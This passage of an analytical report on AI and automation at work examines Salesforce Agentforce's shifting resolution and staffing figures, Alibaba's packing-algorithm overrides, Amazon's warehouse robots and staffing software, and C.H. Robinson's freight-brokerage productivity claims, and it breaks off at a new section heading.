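The first figure comes from Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), and VentureBeat reported the second. A page by Tableau, which Salesforce owns, gives both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" in one sentence for the same milestone of a million. The 76% comes from a Salesforce customer story. The 63% was public by January 15, 2026, so a late-April Salesforce article that repeats it, with the same 2.6 million conversations, adds no new data.

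The 70% figure comes from Salesforce's June announcement of a new product. CX Today's *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard* points out that the figure has no stated time period and no independent audit. Salesforce's *The #1 agentic help solution* then goes back to "more than 63%", but now applies it to over five million conversations and adds the word "instantly".

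These rates are probably not all averages over every conversation to date using the same definition. If they were, Agentforce would have resolved 1.64 million of the first 2.6 million conversations and 3.01 million of the first 4.3 million, or 81% of the 1.7 million in between. At 63% of five million, it would then have resolved only 140,000 of the next 700,000, or 20%. Such a large drop within months is unlikely. The last page may pair an old percentage with a new conversation count, or "instantly" may describe a narrower measure.

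Salesforce's published definitions don't fully explain the resolution rate it reported for Agentforce. Its guide to support metrics counts a conversation as resolved if it ends without a handoff to a person, and as abandoned if the customer leaves before asking anything. Under these definitions, every conversation in which the customer asks a question is either resolved or handed off. But Salesforce reported that Agentforce resolved 76% of queries and escalated only 5%, which leaves 19% in neither group. Either Salesforce included abandoned sessions in the total, or it used a stricter definition of resolution than the one in its guide.

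The guide also says that after a year of operation Salesforce added a separate measure for customers who ask for a person immediately. That would have been around the time the rate fell from 76% to 63%, so the accounting may have changed then. But Salesforce calls this group a small percentage, so it seems unlikely to explain the whole 13-point drop.

Part of the fall may be real. Salesforce first reported that Agentforce resolved 86% of its 12,000 conversations in Japanese, a language it added on June 20, 2025. Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started* reports a rate of 77% at 50,000 conversations. If both are running averages, Agentforce resolved 74% of the later 38,000 conversations. Customers may ask a new tool easy questions first and harder ones once they trust it, which would lower the rate even if the agent got no worse.

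Some evidence suggests that the agent improved. Zachary Stauber, who leads the team that evaluates Agentforce on the help site, describes a twice-monthly test with several hundred realistic but invented questions. An AI judge marks the answers against criteria that staff wrote. Stauber reports that the share of first answers that were relevant, correct and complete rose from 60% to 76%. The test covers only the first reply, so it isn't comparable with a resolution rate, but a customer who gets a poor answer can also leave without reaching a person.

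A company can also change the handoff rate deliberately. At first Agentforce handed only 1% of conversations to people, and the team celebrated. Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, told VentureBeat that when the team read the conversations, they found frustrated customers asking for a person while the agent kept trying. Salesforce made staff easier to reach, and handoffs rose to about 5%. Customers presumably needed as much human work before the change as after it, but could get less of it.

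### One queue of 100 customers

Companies use four overlapping measures to track customers who start with an AI agent. The containment rate is the share of conversations that end without a transfer to a person, and the escalation rate is the share that are transferred. The resolution rate is meant to be the share in which the AI solved the problem. Deflection means that a customer who would otherwise have contacted support staff does not. Nobody can observe what the customer would have done, so firms often count everyone who used the AI and did not reach staff as deflected. Definitions also vary. Salesforce's product training material, for example, uses "deflected" for sessions that ended at the user's request.

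Resolution is the hardest to define because many customers stop typing without saying whether the answer helped. Salesforce now charges companies $2 for each conversation its Help Agent resolves, so it has had to write a definition. According to Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, the conversation must have at least two turns of messages, and the customer's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. The conversation must also either end without being passed to a person or end with explicitly positive feedback. A chat in which the customer goes silent for two hours therefore counts as resolved. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, a Salesforce executive replied that the company cannot see why a customer closes a tab.

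Other suppliers treat silence differently, and the same agent would get a different score from each company. Microsoft counts a session as resolved if the user confirms it, or if the user doesn't respond and the agent's logic classifies the session as successful. HubSpot makes the result final 72 hours after the customer's last message. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a favorable verdict from an AI judge.

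To see the size of the effect, suppose 100 customers open the AI chat on a company's help site, and the company later manages to find out what happened to all of them.

| What happened | Customers |
|---|---|
| Left before asking a question | 10 |
| Asked for a person immediately and got one | 8 |
| Went to a person after the AI failed | 12 |
| Told the AI that it had solved the problem | 30 |
| Left silently with the problem solved | 20 |
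| Left silently with the problem unsolved and gave up | 8 |
| Left silently with the problem unsolved and telephoned staff a week later | 12 |

The company could truthfully publish any of the following rates.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution without a transfer, leaving out customers who wanted a person immediately | 70 of 82 | 85% |
| Containment, all sessions | 80 of 100 | 80% |
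| Resolution without a transfer, customers who asked a question | 70 of 90 | 78% |
| Deflection, all customers who never reached staff | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Problems the AI solved | 50 of 90 | 56% |
| Resolution confirmed by the customer | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Escalation, customers who asked a question | 20 of 90 | 22% |

The eight customers who gave up raise every measure that relies on the absence of a transfer. The chat system counts the 12 who phoned a week later as resolved, and the telephone system records them as 12 new cases. To link the two records, the company has to recognize the same customer and problem in both systems. CX Today therefore advises buyers to ask how often customers reopen a case or contact the company again.

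The 85% and 56% describe the same queue, yet they differ by more than Salesforce's 84% and 63% do. Different definitions alone could therefore explain the gap between Salesforce's figures, though we can't tell from the figures whether they do.

The seven rates also don't measure how much the staff's work has fallen. Suppose that before the company introduced the AI, 40 of these 100 customers would have contacted staff and the rest would have searched the help pages or given up. Staff now deal with 32 of them, so the number of cases they handle has fallen by 20%. Their hours may have fallen by less, as happened at the luggage insurer.

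### Five percent fewer cases and 44% fewer staff

In July 2025, Salesforce's AI agent, Agentforce, was resolving 84% of queries, yet the number of cases reaching support staff had fallen by only 5%, according to VentureBeat. Tableau reports that traffic to the help site had risen by 2% over the same period. The site gets more than 60 million visits a year, so many of the questions Agentforce answered probably came from people who would otherwise have looked for an article rather than opened a case.

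The reported staff cut is much larger. In April 2025 the chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he oversaw about 9,000 support staff and thought about half could move to other roles, as March (2025) wrote in *Salesforce Hopes to Shift Half of Its 9,000 Customer Support Agents*. By early September he had said on a podcast that he had cut the number by 44%, from 9,000 to about 5,000, because "I need less heads". If 5,000 people handled 95% of the cases that 9,000 used to handle, each handled 71% more cases than before.

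A 5% drop in cases cannot by itself account for a 44% drop in staff. Each remaining employee could handle more cases if AI also helps with those cases, or if Salesforce previously had more support staff than it needed. Case numbers may also have fallen further between July and September, and "support" may include people who never handled individual cases.

It is also unclear where 4,000 people went. VentureBeat reported that Salesforce had moved 500 support engineers to other roles. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says it cut 4,000 support jobs* quotes a company statement saying that Salesforce had redeployed hundreds of employees and no longer needed to actively replace support engineers who left. Even if a third of support staff normally leave in a year, four months without replacements would remove only about 1,000. Together with the 500 transfers, that leaves some 2,500 unexplained. The reduction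 may have begun before April, when the 9,000 figure may already have been out of date, or Benioff may have included moves that had not yet happened. Both of his figures were round numbers from interviews, which are a weak basis for dating a sudden fall in labor.

Some of the people who left the support team still work on customer support. Stauber doubled his evaluation team by recruiting from the support organization. The evaluators write test questions, examine failed answers and classify the causes. Salesforce also deleted thousands of outdated or duplicate help articles because they interfered with the agent's answers. A count of support staff leaves out all of this upkeep.

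The volume that people still handle has probably changed less than the headcount. In September 2025, Benioff said that AI and staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, and HR Dive reported that the AI handled its share over nine months. In May 2026, *Salesforce’s AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reported that the AI had handled four million inquiries over 15 months, twice as many as people had, which puts the human total at about two million. If both human totals cover the same periods as the AI's, the number people handled per month fell by about 20%, from 167,000 to 133,000.

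That decline is uncertain. According to the current help-site page, staff still receive around two million requests a year, again 167,000 a month, though that sentence may be old. Fisher's figures also include the telephone line, and the 15 months start well after the October 2024 launch. The AI's volume reached twice the human volume mostly because the AI handled more conversations. The counts also treat a two-minute password answer the same as a technical case that takes an engineer all day.

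### How typical the two companies are

Other companies have reached similar automation rates without similar cuts. Mitchell notes that ServiceNow, a rival of Salesforce, deflected 75% of queries with AI and kept its headcount steady. Among businesses that use Agentforce, Salesforce (2026) found that escalations held at 32% between February 2025 and April 2026 while the number of chats grew enormously. The AI agents solved about seven in ten chats without help, so the resolution and escalation rates add up to roughly 100%, unlike those for Salesforce's own help site. Because the escalation rate stayed constant, the number of chats passed to people grew as fast as the total.

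The best evidence on headcount comes from a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% said their organizations had reduced support staff because of AI. Those organizations had cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. If Benioff's numbers are right, Salesforce cut a share more than two and a half times as large in far less time. If the other 79% of organizations are counted as zero, the average reduction across all 275 is 3.5%.

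That 3.5% gives a team of 20 the same weight as a team of 9,000, so it does not estimate the share of jobs lost. It may also miss slower reductions. In the same survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and 39% were moving support staff to other business units, while only 20% used forced reductions. A leader whose team shrinks because nobody replaces those who resign may not call this a cut, or may not attribute it to AI. Headcount would then fall gradually over several years, even at a company whose AI took over most of the chats in a single month.

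New work offsets some of the reduction. More than half of the leaders had hired specialists to support their AI projects, and 71% were moving support staff into different roles within customer service. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all of this rehiring followed cuts made because of AI, a third of the organizations that made such cuts have already reversed at least some of them. Gartner predicts that half will have done so by 2027. Its analysts say the reversals happen because companies cut staff based on what they expected AI to do, before measuring what it could do.

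## Warehouse work at Alibaba and Amazon

When AI answers a customer at Klarna, one system both chooses the reply and sends it. In a warehouse, decisions and physical work can be split between machines and people. Software may choose the box for an order that a person then packs, or a robot may carry shelves to a person who picks out the items. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, researchers measured how often packers did not follow a computer's decisions. The published figures on Amazon mostly concern whether people or machines do the physical work.

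### A packing algorithm that learned from overrides

Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division, used an algorithm to choose the box for each order and the sequence in which to pack the items, so as to leave as little empty space as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that packers overrode the algorithm's choice of box for 5.8% of packages. The packers typically switched to a larger box, which took extra time and used more material.

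Packers therefore followed about 94% of the instructions, while the call center staff in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 38% of the AI's suggestions. This doesn't mean packers trusted their software more, because the box instruction applied unless the packer did something else, whereas a support worker could simply ignore a suggestion.

Sun and colleagues give two explanations for the overrides. Sometimes packers had a better solution because they knew something the algorithm did not. For example, a packer might see that a product is bulkier than listed. In other cases, packers were unable or unwilling to follow the instruction exactly. A packer with a queue of orders may take a bigger box rather than work out how to fit nine items into one with no room to spare. The override rate counts both kinds, but only the better-informed overrides show that the algorithm chose the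 wrong box.

The researchers then redesigned the algorithm to anticipate overrides. A machine-learning model predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and the algorithm adjusted its instructions for those packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%.

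For an order of six mugs, the old algorithm might assign a medium box. The packer takes a large one instead, and the system records an override. The new algorithm assigns the large box, the packer uses it, and the system records no override. The packer's judgment that the mugs need a large box is now part of the software. A lower override rate is therefore not evidence that human knowledge has stopped mattering, since the improvement depended on records of what packers had done.

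The override rate probably also missed some of the trouble that the old instructions caused. The new algorithm prevented 57 switches per 1,000 targeted packages. If those switches explained the whole saving, each would have had to add 79% of the average packing time (0.045 / 0.057). This is possible if packers often filled the small box before giving up on it. More likely, the new instructions also helped packers who would have struggled with the small box but made everything fit. The system would have recorded them as following the algorithm, with no sign of the difficulty.

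After the redesign, people still packed every order, and the targeted packages took about 95.5% as long to pack as before. At Alibaba's scale, the algorithm could still save more than $2.6 million a year, according to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020).

Such an algorithm may still need new data on overrides, because new products keep arriving. But once it assigns the large box in advance, nobody can observe whether the packer would have chosen it. Leaving a small random share of orders on the old algorithm would preserve that information. The journal accepted the study in July 2020, so its 5.8% override rate is no guide to how often packers override current systems.

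### Amazon managers and the staffing software

The newest evidence on warehouse overrides concerns managers. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Business Insider then obtained internal documents and messages showing that managers were overriding, disabling or dodging Amazon's staffing software. Some found loopholes that let them add staff hours, and some asked their superiors to turn the controls off, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*.

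Many of the managers' reasons for overriding the software resemble those behind the better-informed overrides at Alibaba. They said the software overreacted to brief slowdowns, pulled people out of urgent areas and didn't account for which workers were good at which jobs. But managers are also responsible for the output of their own area, so they have a reason to keep more people there than is best for the building as a whole, and might override a correct recommendation to do so. Amazon could test whether the overrides help by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and comparing hours and late packages, much as Alibaba randomized orders. The reports include neither such a comparison nor an override rate.

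One Amazon planning document called "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). The roadmaps also set a target of fewer manual staffing interventions, as Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026) reports. If Amazon blocks overrides, the override rate will fall, as it did at Alibaba, but without any of the managers' knowledge being added to the software. Amazon rejects this account, saying that it is piloting the tools at a small number of sites, that they inform managers' judgment without replacing it, and that the quotations come from an early planning document.

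The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours a year, a figure Amazon calls inaccurate and hypothetical. At 2,000 hours per full-time job, that would be about 3,500 jobs, or 0.3% of Amazon's US workforce. Software could thus take over an important minute-by-minute decision while barely changing the amount of human labor.

Both managers and workers use discretion in a warehouse. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of how Amazon's warehouse workers respond to algorithmic management. A count of managers' overrides would miss whatever workers do on their own to get around the system.

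### A million robots

Amazon entered robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, whose low, wheeled robots carry shelves across the warehouse floor. The table lists the main figures that Amazon and the press have published since then.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | about 200,000 in 2020 | over 1 million in mid-2025 |
| Employees in the United States | under 400,000 in 2018 | almost 1.2 million in 2025 |
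| Average employees per facility | 1,000 in 2020 | 670 in 2024 |
| Packages per employee per year | 175 in 2015 | 3,870 in 2024 |

The 2020 robot count is derived from the fivefold increase reported in Retail Gazette's *Amazon robots set to outnumber humans in warehouses* (2025), and the 2018 workforce from a New York Times report that the workforce had more than tripled since then. The last two rows are Wall Street Journal figures, as reported in The Washington Times (2025).

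Figures from late 2026 are vaguer. In October, 凤凰网's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026) still put Amazon's robot fleet at more than a million and its worldwide workforce at over 1.5 million. In November, Koetsier wrote in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (2026) that Amazon had "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million" robots and roughly as many operations staff.

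A warehouse with as many robots as people would not necessarily divide the work equally between them. GeekWire describes Hercules, which brings shelves to workers so they walk less, and Sparrow, an arm that picks up individual items. Each counts as one robot, but they do different parts of a worker's job. Robots outnumbered people in at least one building long ago, according to the headline of The Christian Science Monitor's *In Amazon warehouse, robots outnumber humans 2 to 1*. An Amazon executive said at the time that the company would keep hiring because it was growing.

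The robot count also leaves out AI that makes or supports decisions. DeepFleet, which directs the robots' movements, made their travel 10% more efficient, according to GeekWire. If robots finish their trips sooner, Amazon may need fewer of them for the same work. Project Eluna, presented in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* on Amazon's website (Greenawalt, 2025), moves no packages but helps the people who run a warehouse make decisions.

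### Why packages per employee rose 22-fold

Most of the rise from 175 to 3,870 packages per employee, which GeekWire attributes to automation, probably comes from Amazon shipping more of its own packages. The Journal's figure counts only those packages, and Amazon used to hand most of its orders to other carriers. When Amazon had just over 200,000 workers, it thanked them for shipping more than a billion items in one holiday season, or about 5,000 items per person. Even at three items per package, that is over nine times the supposed annual output of 175 packages, and it took only a few weeks.

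Amazon delivered fewer than 15% of its own packages in January 2017, and within three years that share had risen to 47.6%, according to Knight in *Amazon's logistics empire at work*. At a constant number of orders per employee, this change alone would have more than tripled the number of packages Amazon delivered per employee, with no change in warehouse work.

The denominator is also a problem, because it leaves out many of the people who deliver Amazon's packages. FreightWaves' *US parcel market to grow 36% by 2030, Pitney Bowes says* puts Amazon's American volume at 6.3 billion parcels in 2024. Dividing that by 1.5 million employees gives 4,200, close to the published 3,870, so the Journal seems to have divided by everyone Amazon employs, including office staff. Transport Topics' *Amazon Is Its Own Biggest Mailman, Shipping 3.5 Billion Parcels* reports that contractors employed another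 75,000 drivers for Amazon in the United States. When Amazon moves a delivery from UPS to one of these contractors, its packages per employee go up, but the human work stays about the same.

Figures for more recent years are less distorted. Amazon handled 5.2 billion American parcels in 2022, according to a Journal report excerpted on Slashdot, and 6.7 billion in 2025, according to Postal Times' *Amazon overtakes US Postal Service as largest parcel carrier*, an increase of 29%. If headcount stayed about level, packages per employee rose by roughly 9% a year, though part of that rise still came from Amazon taking over deliveries from UPS.

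The fall in staff per facility is also hard to interpret, because the average very likely includes delivery stations, the smaller buildings where drivers collect packages. GeekWire estimates that 1.2 million people work in Amazon's warehouses. At 670 per facility, they would fill about 1,800 buildings, ten times the 175 fulfillment centers in an earlier Amazon fact sheet. If a company with 100 warehouses of 1,000 people each opens 100 delivery stations of 340 people each, its average falls from 1,000 to 670 even though staffing at the warehouses hasn't changed.

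### Less labor per package, more people

Amazon's American workforce more than tripled in the years when it installed most of its robots. Total labor can grow while each package takes less of it, as happened at the luggage insurer when its claims doubled. If robots cut the human time per package by 25% and sales double, a retailer needs 50% more people. Employment would fall only if the time per package dropped by more than half.

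The robots may have caused some of the growth in sales. In the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon robots speed customer orders but may lead to fewer workers* (2014), an Amazon executive said that warehouses with Kiva robots held 50% more stock and processed orders in as little as 13 minutes instead of well over an hour. Wider choice and faster delivery bring in customers, and filling their orders takes people as well as robots. Amazon also added jobs unrelated to the robots when it built its own delivery network.

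Hours per package can also fall because people work faster. 凤凰网 cites a 2025 study in the journal *ILR Review* that found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77% more minor injuries linked to repetitive motion. Workers described the robotic sites as physically lighter but faster and more mentally tiring. Some of the time saved may therefore come from more intense work, which hours alone do not measure. Jacobin's *A Sober Look at Amazon’s Automation Drive* (2025) predicts that future efficiency gains will come largely from surveillance and discipline, and that employment will not collapse.

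### Hires avoided and jobs removed

In October 2025, The New York Times reported on internal Amazon forecasts. According to the passage reproduced by Human Progress, Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. Executives had told the board they hoped automation would keep the American workforce from growing, even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. That would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 600,000 people.

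The avoided hires in this forecast are the difference between Amazon's future workforce and the larger one it would otherwise have had. The forecast would come true if Amazon employed 1.2 million Americans in 2033, the same number as in 2025. Many headlines still reported the avoided hires as jobs lost, including *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025).

It would still halve labor per product compared with 2025. Even without the automation, Amazon apparently expected to need about 1.8 million people (1.2 million plus 600,000) to sell twice as much, which is 25% less labor per product than in 2025. Perhaps Amazon assumed other savings, or that office staff would not have to double.

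A company with Amazon's staff turnover can cut jobs very quickly by not replacing workers who leave. Before the pandemic, Amazon lost about 3% of its hourly workers each week, according to a Times investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 workers that stopped hiring would have about 670 after 13 weeks, without any layoffs. Layoff announcements are therefore a poor measure of robots' effect on jobs. Amazon did announce about 14,000 job cuts in the month the forecasts appeared, but these were corporate jobs, according to *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers* (Roytburg, 2025).

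Amazon called the leaked documents incomplete and pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the holidays. It declined to say how many of those jobs were full-time, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon robots may replace 500K-plus jobs in years ahead* (2025). If all 250,000 worked full-time for ten weeks, they would supply as much labor as 48,000 year-round employees. Seasonal hiring also reflects the rise in demand before Christmas, so it doesn't show how much labor Amazon will need per package in 2033.

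Amazon's chief roboticist made a better argument to Fortune (2025). When asked whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees would need fewer as it added robots, he said it could have "a thousand or more". He reasoned that it would process more orders, which would create more errors and unusual cases for people to handle, and that the robots would need maintenance. He and the forecasts could both be right. If each warehouse keeps its staff but handles twice the volume, Amazon needs half as many warehouses for the same sales, and the avoided hires would have worked in the warehouses it didn't build.

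Robot maintenance is unlikely to make up much of the difference. According to HR Grapevine (2025), a manager at one robot-heavy warehouse told the Times that 100 of its 2,500 employees oversaw robots. If that 4% applied to Amazon's whole American workforce, about 48,000 employees would oversee robots. Amazon often cites the 700,000 employees it has trained in technical skills since 2019, but many of them may have left or never worked with robots.

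### One building at a time

Amazon installed its early robots in new buildings. The Los Angeles Times reported ten "eighth-generation" warehouses in 2014, and a later Amazon fact sheet listed robots in 26 of the company's 175 fulfillment centers. The robots needed a different floor plan because they brought shelves to the workers, who no longer needed wide aisles. A building designed this way uses less human labor per package from the day it opens, while the labor needed in older buildings stays the same.

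Amazon's current model is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that opened in 2024. It needs about 25% fewer staff, and Amazon plans to copy the design at roughly 40 sites, according to *Leaked Documents Outline Amazon Push to Automate 75% of Operations*, Particle.news' summary of the Times report. If each site would otherwise employ 2,500 people, the 40 sites would need 25,000 fewer workers, or about 2% of Amazon's American workforce. A 25% reduction at each building would therefore look like a slight, gradual decline across the company, especially if the buildings opened over several years.

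Those 25,000 jobs are less than a sixth of the 160,000 hires that Amazon expected to avoid by 2027. The rest would have to come from other buildings or much deeper cuts. The Times reported that Amazon was trying to design warehouses that employ few people and handle very fast deliveries.

Plans like these can fail. Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system of coordinated robot arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it in its warehouses by late February 2026. Robots that stay in use also break down. A journalist's tour of a new Amazon warehouse near Nashville started late because staff were repairing a robotic system that had stopped (Fortune, 2024).

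Amazon could enforce its software's staffing recommendations at every warehouse on the same day, without constructing new buildings. Decisions about where people work would then pass from managers to software, but nearly all of the same people would still be there to pick and pack.

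## Freight brokerage at C.H. Robinson

A freight broker finds trucks for companies that have goods to move. Its employees work through quotes, emails and phone calls, so software can handle more of their work than it can in a warehouse. C.H. Robinson, one of the largest brokers in North America, measures its productivity in shipments per person per day. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, productivity has risen by more than 40% since the end of 2022, which the company credits to "Lean AI", its name for AI combined with a program of continuous improvement. The gain is consistent with the company's figures on staff and volume, but it is much less clear how much of it came from AI.

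### One shipment from request to invoice

Suppose a juice maker in Atlanta needs a truck to take 20 pallets to a supermarket warehouse in Dallas. A broker charges the juice maker $2,000, pays a trucking company $1,700 and keeps $300, or 15% of the price. C.H. Robinson's North American trucking division kept about the same share in 2025.

| Step | What happens | Who does it at C.H. Robinson |
|---|---|---|
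| Request | The juice maker describes the load and the dates | The customer's staff or software |
| Price quote | The broker offers to move it for $2,000 | AI can do it |
| Order entry | The details go into the broker's system | AI can do it |
| Choice of carrier | A trucking company accepts $1,700 | Employees choose with software, or the carrier books the load online |
| Appointment | Both warehouses agree on a time | AI can do it |
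| Tracking | The broker follows the truck and updates the arrival time | Employees and software, with AI estimating delays |
| Invoice | The broker pays the carrier and bills the customer | Partly automated |
| Exceptions | The truck breaks down, or the warehouse turns it away | Employees, with AI doing some of the checking |

The company had more than 30 AI agents when it published the report. The number of agents is a poor measure of labor, since one agent might write thousands of quotes a day and another might handle a rare problem. The list of automated steps also doesn't include the share of quotes or appointments that the agents complete.

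Some of the work has also moved to other companies. When a carrier searches for loads and books one online, its dispatcher does part of what a broker's employee used to do by phone. C.H. Robinson's labor per shipment falls, but the total human time per shipment may fall by less.

### Shipments per person

Output per employee is the inverse of labor per unit of output. If each person handles 40% more shipments, each shipment takes 1 / 1.4 = 71% as much labor as before, so labor per shipment falls 29%, not 40%. In the terms used for the luggage insurer, the retained labor share is 71%.

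The company handled about 37 million shipments in 2025 with an average of 12,733 employees. If each employee works 250 eight-hour days a year, that is about 41 minutes of employee time per shipment, including the time of accountants, engineers and managers. Headcount is a reasonable stand-in for hours because 99% of employees work full-time.

C.H. Robinson publishes average headcount and changes in volume, so readers can check the productivity claim. The check works best for the North American trucking division, because the company sold its European trucking business in February 2025. The division's two main services are truckload, in which one customer's freight fills a truck, and less-than-truckload (LTL), in which several customers share one.

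| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employees, whole company | 16,041 | 14,386 | 12,733 |
| Average employees, North American trucking | 6,469 | 5,696 | 5,158 |
| Truckload volume, change on the year before | | −2.5% | +0.5% |
| LTL volume, change on the year before | | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Estimated shipments, trucking (2023 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Employees per shipment, trucking (2023 = 100) | 100 | 88 | 79 |
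| Shipments per employee, trucking (2023 = 100) | 100 | 114 | 127 |

The calculations in the last three rows weight the two services equally. The final figure would be 123 if nearly all shipments were truckload and 130 if nearly all were LTL. Labor per shipment in the division therefore fell by roughly a fifth in two years. Volume barely changed, so almost all of the decline came from having fewer employees.

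A gain of 27% is compatible with the company's "more than 40%" because the company measures from an earlier date. The two figures agree if average productivity in 2023 was about 10% above its level at the end of 2022. That is plausible because, in the fall of 2023, chief executive Dave Bozeman reported an 18% increase for the year to date, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson has weak quarter as expected, but productivity rises*.

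Some shipments take more work than others, though. If a broker's customers switch from truckload to LTL and an LTL shipment takes less of an employee's time, shipments per person will rise without any automation. Revenue per employee would be a worse measure because it moves with freight prices. 方 (2026) reports in *羅賓遜全球物流財報優預期 股價仍重挫逾一成創 52 週新低* that freight rates had gone up and the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 29.5% higher than a year earlier. In 2025, total revenue fell by 8.4% even though North American trucking volume rose by 1%.

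### How much of the gain came from AI

The timing casts doubt on the claim that AI caused the whole gain. If Bozeman was measuring from the end of 2022, productivity rose 18% in the first nine months and needed to rise only another 19% over the next 27 months for the total gain to reach 40%. Those first nine months ended less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is very early for AI agents to have transformed a large company's work. Job cuts alone could have produced most of that early gain. If volume holds steady, a company that cuts 14% of its staff raises shipments per person by 16%, whatever the reason for the cut.

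The company had a strong reason to cut staff. Its truckload business earned $1.56 billion after paying carriers in 2022 and $1.04 billion in 2023, a drop of a third. A business coming out of a boom may have more people than it needs, in which case measuring from the end of 2022 exaggerates later efficiency gains.

A weak freight market also makes each shipment easier to arrange. C.H. Robinson tracks how many carriers it contacts, on average, before one accepts a load. For most of 2024 and 2025 this average was 1.2, which is very low. If trucks became scarce and it rose to 1.8, the same number of loads would take 50% more contacts. The figure comes from the part of the company that manages freight for large customers, but scarce trucks would presumably mean more work for its other brokers too.

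The weak market can't be the whole explanation. In the fourth quarter of 2025, C.H. Robinson moved about 3% more truckloads than a year earlier, while the Cass index of freight shipments fell by 7.6%. The company was winning business from competitors even though it had far fewer employees than before. If it had cut staff and let service get worse, it would probably have lost customers. 2026 is a better test, because higher freight rates suggest that trucks have become harder to find. If shipments per person kept rising anyway, the case for automation as the cause would be stronger.

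The most useful comparison is with the company's own Global Forwarding division, which arranges ocean freight, air freight and customs clearance. C.H. Robinson (2026) announced in October 2026 that it was introducing Lean AI for these three services. But the division had already cut its average headcount by 18%, from 5,222 in 2023 to 4,284 in 2025, while its volumes grew slightly. Average headcount in the company's North American trucking business fell by 20% over the same period.

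| 2023 to 2025 | Volume | Shipments per employee |
|---|---|---|
| North American trucking | +1% | +27% |
| Ocean freight | +1% | +23% |
| Air freight | +4% | +26% |
| Customs | +6% | +29% |

The last three rows divide each service's volume by the headcount of the whole division, so they are rough estimates. (Air freight volume is in tons.) Still, the two divisions improved by about the same amount, even though the company announced Lean AI for one of them only after the period ended. This suggests that much of the gain came from something they shared, such as pressure to cut costs or the company's program of process improvements.

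The comparison is imperfect because Global Forwarding may have used some AI before the announcement, and the annual report for 2025 already credits Lean AI with productivity gains across the company. Earnings also fell further in its ocean business than in truckload in 2023, so it may have had more spare staff to begin with. The company could measure the effect of AI properly by comparing offices that received a particular AI agent early with offices that received it late, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with support staff.

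### The European sale, resignations and contractors

According to the annual report, average headcount for the whole company fell by 1,653 in 2025. North American trucking and Global Forwarding, which did not include the European business, accounted for 932 of the decline. The rest of the company accounted for 721, so the European sale probably explains less than half of the decline. The sale does not affect the trucking calculation.

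The reasons for the other cuts are harder to separate. In its third-quarter 2025 release on Business Wire, the company attributed lower personnel costs to the sale and to "cost optimization efforts and productivity improvements", but did not say how much each contributed. Even a separate figure for productivity would include improvements unrelated to AI, such as removing a needless approval.

Resignations could explain how the company shrank, but not why it needed fewer people. In 2025, 19% of its average workforce left, including 11%, or about 1,400 people, who resigned. The company could have shrunk by about a tenth just by not replacing those who resigned. It also recorded $30 million in severance and related costs, so it did not rely on resignations alone.

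Moving work abroad affects shipments per person only if the people who take it over are not employees. If C.H. Robinson moves a job from Chicago to its own office in Mexico, headcount stays the same, and the job stays in the "North America" column of its staff table. If it gives the job to an outside contractor, headcount falls and shipments per person rise. At the end of 2025 the company had 11,855 employees and 761 contingent workers, but the second count may not include everyone who works for its suppliers. The trucking division spent less on purchased services, including contingent workers, in 2025 than in 2024, so a large shift to contractors there in 2025 is unlikely, but one could have happened in 2023 or 2024.

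The trucking headcount probably also leaves out the people who build and maintain the AI. *C.H. Robinson's q4 2025 earnings summary* mentions more than 450 engineers and data scientists who build the company's AI agents. If all 450 were new since 2023 and worked only for North American trucking, labor per shipment in the division would have fallen by 14% instead of 21%. The true correction must be smaller, since they serve the whole company and many probably joined earlier.

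The series will soon become harder to interpret. C.H. Robinson has agreed to buy RXO, another large truck broker, for $5.8 billion, according to Reuters' *C.H. Robinson to buy for US$5.8 billion in truck broking expansion* (2026). 金融界's *美股异动* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, and that C.H. Robinson plans to use AI to improve operations and to save $300 million within two years. If RXO's employees handle fewer shipments each, the combined average will drop on the day of the merger, even though nobody's work has changed. If the company then cuts duplicate jobs in finance or management, the average will rise again even if AI has not taken over any of the brokers' work.

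### How often a person has to step in

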